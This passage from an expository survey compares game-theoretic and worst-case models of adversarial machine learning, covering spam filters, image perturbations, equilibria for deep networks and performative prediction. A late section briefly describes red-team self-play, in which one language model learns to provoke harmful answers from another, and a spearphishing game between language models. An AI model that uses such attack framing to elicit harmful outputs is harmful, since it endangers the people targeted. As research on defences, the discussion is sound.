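Biggio and Roli distrust the games because adversarial learning, they write, is "not a (board) game with well-defined rules", and real attackers may not have the objectives that a model gives them. They suggest observing real attacks and correcting the model if attackers don't behave as it predicts. Rios Insua and colleagues object that the games assume each side knows the other's payoffs, which attackers try to hide.

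The spam experiments of 2004 to 2012 give little reply to these doubts, because no real spammer had to respond to the filters.

Worst-case learning requires assumptions about what the attacker can do, but not about what the attacker wants. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the classifier and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
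|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone by its camera |

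The standard rules come closest to the first row, the only row for which they found no compelling case. Viewers of a pirated boxing match don't mind an oddly cropped picture, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small.

Part of this criticism also applies to the spam games. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, but the adversary in the prediction games starts from an existing message and is penalized for how far the new one is from it. The spammer in the 2004 model also starts from a given message. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who distinguished a spammer with one particular message to deliver from a spammer who will send anything that sells. The games describe the first kind of spammer much better than the second.

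A worst-case guarantee covers only the changes the attacker is allowed to make. Researchers repeatedly found that defences with good scores under the standard rules failed against stronger searches for adversarial examples or against changes outside the rules. Distrust of assumptions about motives is a good reason to avoid the spam games, but not to trust the standard rules, which also make strong assumptions.

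Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to alter any inputs, and can submit ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered colour photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. An attacker submitting random photographs from the same collection would therefore need about 21 attempts on average to find an error by the ordinary network, but only about 8 for the adversarially trained one.

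Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers turn up. Goodfellow set out his own view in a separate passage, arguing that it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. The survey reproduces a comparison in which one defence was better than none only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. A similar calculation is possible for the photographs. Under the strongest attack listed, the ordinary network was right 3.5% of the time and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. If attackers submit a share $p$ of the images, the trained network is more accurate overall when

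$$42.3\,p > 7.9\,(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 16%.

The provider has to guess $p$ from outside the model. In the 2004 game, the share of altered messages follows from the payoffs, so a better filter can reduce the number of attacks as well as catch more of them.

### What it costs to alter an image

A researcher who wanted to include costs would have trouble doing so for images. The explanation that missing data kept costs out of the defence papers is partly an inference. Gilmer and colleagues don't say this, but they do say they left general cost functions out of their own classification for simplicity, and they discuss the economics of attacks without giving figures.

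Their main example is a stop sign, which many papers imagine an attacker altering slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Designing the alteration takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual system, whereas anyone can easily knock the sign over, and that always works. Suppose the subtle alteration costs an attacker 100 and knocking the sign over costs 5. A defence that raises the first cost to 1,000 changes nothing, because the attacker would already choose to knock the sign over. Only a model that includes the attacker's costs can represent this choice.

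By the same reasoning, an imperfect classifier can be worth using. Gilmer and colleagues note that a malware detector with known errors may still be useful if it relies on features that are expensive for attackers to change, or if attackers have little incentive to evade it. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about spam features in 2010, using a model with explicit costs.

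The distance between an original image and an altered one is a poor substitute for the attacker's cost, and it does not measure how different the two look to a person. Two altered versions of a photograph can be equally far from the original by the usual measure while one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but on a fine black-and-white checkerboard it turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest change possible.

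Missing measurements can't be the whole explanation, though, because nobody had measured the spammer's costs either, and the spam games used assumed values. Those games modeled a familiar opponent who wanted to sell something and could send only messages that did so. Most papers on altered images had no comparable opponent to assign even assumed costs to.

### Easier to train and easier to score

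Biggio and Roli call robust optimization, the worst-case approach, "more efficient" than the games. They doubt that the games scale to large data sets and many features, because a learner might have to generate too many simulated attacks to represent the attacker's behaviour. The long running times of Brückner's algorithms support this doubt.

For linear classifiers, the worst case sometimes costs almost nothing to compute. Suppose a filter gives two features the weights 3 and 4, and the attacker wants to lower the score. The damage depends on how the rules limit the change:

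- If each feature may move by up to 1, the score can fall by 3 + 4 = 7, the sum of the absolute weights.
- If the length of the whole change may be at most 1, the score can fall by $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, the length of the weight vector.
- If the absolute changes may add up to at most 1, the score can fall by 4, the largest absolute weight.

The learner can therefore replace the attacker with a penalty on its own weights. Biggio and Roli credit a 2009 paper by Huan Xu and co-workers with establishing this equivalence for linear support vector machines. The equivalence lets a provider choose a regularizer to suit the attack it expects. If a spammer can change only a few words, but can change those completely, the suitable penalty is on the largest weight, which encourages the filter to spread its weight evenly. Researchers had already tried even weights as a rule of thumb. Biggio and Roli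 say such penalties can also approximate game models that take more computation.

Deep networks have no such formula, but Danskin's theorem still lets the learner ignore the attacker's reaction when the game is zero-sum. A learner could keep this shortcut and include a cost of rewriting by minimizing

$$\max_{x'}\,\big[\,L(w, x', y) - W(x, x')\,\big]$$

where $L$ is its loss and $W$ is the attacker's cost. The game is zero-sum again because the learner now counts the attacker's spending as its own gain. That is wrong for email, since a provider gains nothing when a spammer spends more on a message that still gets through. A provider with the right objective has to account for the spammer's reaction, which takes far more computation.

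The worst-case game was attractive because it was easy to train, but a deep-learning group that wanted cost-bearing attackers could have used Li and Vorobeychik's retraining, an approximate method that works with any learning algorithm.

The standard rules also made results easy to compare. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small changes within a fixed distance as a toy problem that would be simple to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. In practice the best methods optimized the score itself and didn't seem to carry over, but the number of papers shows how much researchers value a measure that everyone can compute. A game with payoffs has no such common score. One group might value a successful attack at 20 and another at 200, so a defence could look good in one paper and useless in the other. The lack of a common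 score may have limited reuse as much as computing time did, though this is again an inference.

### What the theorems would need

Mathematics might also have stood in the way. The 2011 theorem reduced the spammer's reply to one number per message because the filter's score was linear. Replace the linear score with a network's score $f(x')$, and let the spammer minimize the same combination of loss and squared distance as before. Setting the slope to zero gives

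$$x' = x - \frac{n\,c}{\rho}\;\ell'\big(f(x')\big)\,\nabla f(x')$$

where $c$ is the weight of the message, $\rho$ the penalty for rewriting and $\ell'$ the slope of the spammer's loss. With a linear filter, $\nabla f$ is the weight vector $w$ everywhere, so the spammer only has to choose how far to go. In a network, the direction depends on $x'$, which is what the spammer is trying to find. For a small colour photograph, the search covers 3,072 numbers instead of one.

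The spammer's reply can also jump when the network's weights change slightly. A network with one input and two simple units can compute the score $1 - |x'|$. A spammer who starts at 0, wants a low score and incurs a penalty of $\tfrac12 x'^2$ for the change does equally well by moving to 1 or to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore switch the reply from one to the other. Such jumps can't happen with the linear filters of 2011.

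The theorem on unique Nash equilibria is no easier to transfer, since it also assumes a linear score. Gao and colleagues observe that most earlier game models used linear classifiers and were applied mainly to spam, but they don't say that this is why others ignored the models.

The missing theorems are probably a minor reason the earlier games were seldom reused. Deep-learning researchers routinely use methods whose guarantees don't quite apply, such as adversarial training. Theorists also later produced new results about equilibria for deep networks, but still left out the attacker's costs.

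### Equilibria return without the costs

Gao and colleagues argue that earlier work on deep networks mostly used simultaneous games, which have a Nash equilibrium only if the players can choose from suitable sets of probability distributions or similarly rich sets. A company that trains one network of a given size has no such choice, so they use a game in which the learner moves first. They prove that when the loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, the equilibrium network has the highest possible accuracy under attack for a network of its structure.

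They also study a learner who cares about ordinary inputs as well as altered ones. Let $R(w)$ be the worst-case loss and $N(w)$ the loss on untouched inputs. Suppose $w_a$ minimizes $R$ alone, as in adversarial training, and $w_c$ minimizes $R + \lambda N$ for some positive $\lambda$. Then

$$R(w_a) \le R(w_c), \qquad R(w_c) + \lambda N(w_c) \le R(w_a) + \lambda N(w_a)$$

because each set of weights is the best for its own objective. Together the two inequalities give $N(w_c) \le N(w_a)$. The compromise network does at least as well on untouched inputs and no better under attack. The weight $\lambda$ plays a part similar to the share of unaltered inputs in the earlier calculation, and the model again takes it as given.

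Other researchers studied randomization. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, Rafael Pinot and co-workers showed in 2020 that the game has no Nash equilibrium when each side makes a fixed choice, and that randomizing gives more robust classifiers. Laurent Meunier and co-workers proved in 2021 that equilibria exist when both sides randomize their choices. In the previous section's example with two networks, a learner that uses the first network for two-thirds of the inputs and the second for the rest cuts its loss from 1 to 2/3.

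That works only if the attacker can't tell which network will handle its input. Athanasakos and Perlaza study a follower that knows the leader's probabilities but gets only a noisy view of the actual move. They prove that the leader's loss lies between its loss at the Nash equilibrium and its loss when the follower sees the move exactly. In the two-network example, if the attacker receives a signal that correctly identifies the network three times out of four, the learner's best plan is to use the first network 40% of the time, for a loss of 0.8. They don't test their abstract model on a classifier, but partial knowledge of the filter is a realistic assumption for spam too.

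Maria-Florina Balcan and co-workers reported in 2023 that adversarial training can fail to settle when the attacker and classifier take turns responding to each other, even if the classifier is linear. For example, suppose one feature equals 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the attacker can move it by up to 1.5.

1. If the learner gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves class A down to −0.5 and class B up to 0.5.
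2. The learner trains on these altered examples and gives the feature a negative weight.
3. The attacker reverses direction and moves class A up to 2.5 and class B down to −2.5.
4. The learner returns to a positive weight, and the cycle starts again.

At the equilibrium the learner ignores the feature and the attacker moves both classes to 0, where the feature carries no information. Dalvi and colleagues' repeated spam game oscillated in the same way. So players can still chase each other's last move in a zero-sum game. Updating the weights in small steps, as is usual in network training, can reduce this problem.

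None of these researchers modelled whether an attack is worth its cost, not even Robey and colleagues, whose game is general-sum. They had the mathematical skill to do so, and some of them knew the spam papers. The lack of a particular attacker to model therefore seems a more important reason for the earlier games' neglect than missing theorems or ignorance of the literature.

### Games with language models

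Large language models, programs that generate text in reply to written instructions called prompts, brought back attackers with recognizable aims. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) models spearphishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message to a particular person. The sender moves first and the recipient replies. Each side uses a language model and chooses the prompt that guides the model's reasoning. Each side's prompt determines the probabilities of its possible messages or responses.

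The attacker moves first here, as in Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' spam model and unlike in the 2011 game. Who moves first depends on which of the defender's decisions the model covers. A recipient reads a message before deciding what to do, but a company that has trained a filter or a language model committed to it before the message arrived.

Zhu drops the assumption that the leader, here the sender of a prompt, knows how the follower will respond. The sender instead holds a conjecture about the recipient, chosen from a family of possible models. In equilibrium, the conjecture is the model in the family closest to how the recipient actually behaves, and the prompt is the best one given that conjecture. The conjecture can still be wrong if no model in the family fits. This partly answers Rios Insua and colleagues' complaint about shared knowledge, but they would have the defender average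 over many possibilities, while Zhu's sender relies on a single best conjecture.

Each side's payoff depends on the message and the response. A modeller could lower the sender's payoff for messages that take more effort, but the general definitions have no separate term for the cost of an attack. Zhu's spearphishing game is still general-sum, because the sender and the recipient each have their own payoffs.

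Companies can also train a language model for safety by self-play, in which one model learns to provoke harmful answers while another learns to avoid them. If the attacking model's reward is simply the defending model's failure, the game is zero-sum and includes no penalty for making an attempt. A real attacker may spend time, pay fees or risk losing an account with each attempt. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly noted that a social media site might ban someone after one prohibited image upload.

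Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an attacker and each attempt costs 1. If 2% of attempts succeed, an attempt earns 2 on average and the attacker carries on. If a better defence lowers the rate to 0.5%, an attempt earns only 0.5 and the attacker gives up. Both defences would fail a worst-case test, which checks whether any attempt can succeed. The test therefore misses an improvement that would stop attackers who want money, though it is the better guide when an attacker would pay almost anything for one success.

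### People who adapt to a score

Costs remained part of research on people who change their behaviour because a model scores them. In strategic classification, a loan applicant changes an application only if the better decision is worth the trouble, which is the same calculation the spammer makes in the 2004 model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys a broader field that began in 2020 and covers any model whose use changes the data it is later applied to. Customers may alter their payment patterns to improve a credit score, or drivers may crowd onto a route because a navigation system predicted it would be fast. The survey counts adversarial attacks as a special case and describes Stackelberg games as closely related.

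The field writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use, and distinguishes two goals. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself, so retraining wouldn't change it:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\; \text{Risk}\big(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})\big)$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each faces the data that it produces:

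$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta\; \text{Risk}\big(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)\big)$$

In the spam game with one message, the stable weight is the Nash solution, 0.346, and the optimal weight is the filter-first solution, 0.290. Repeated retraining can usually find a stable model if people's reactions are smooth enough. Finding the optimal model is harder because it requires knowing how people would react to models that have never been used.
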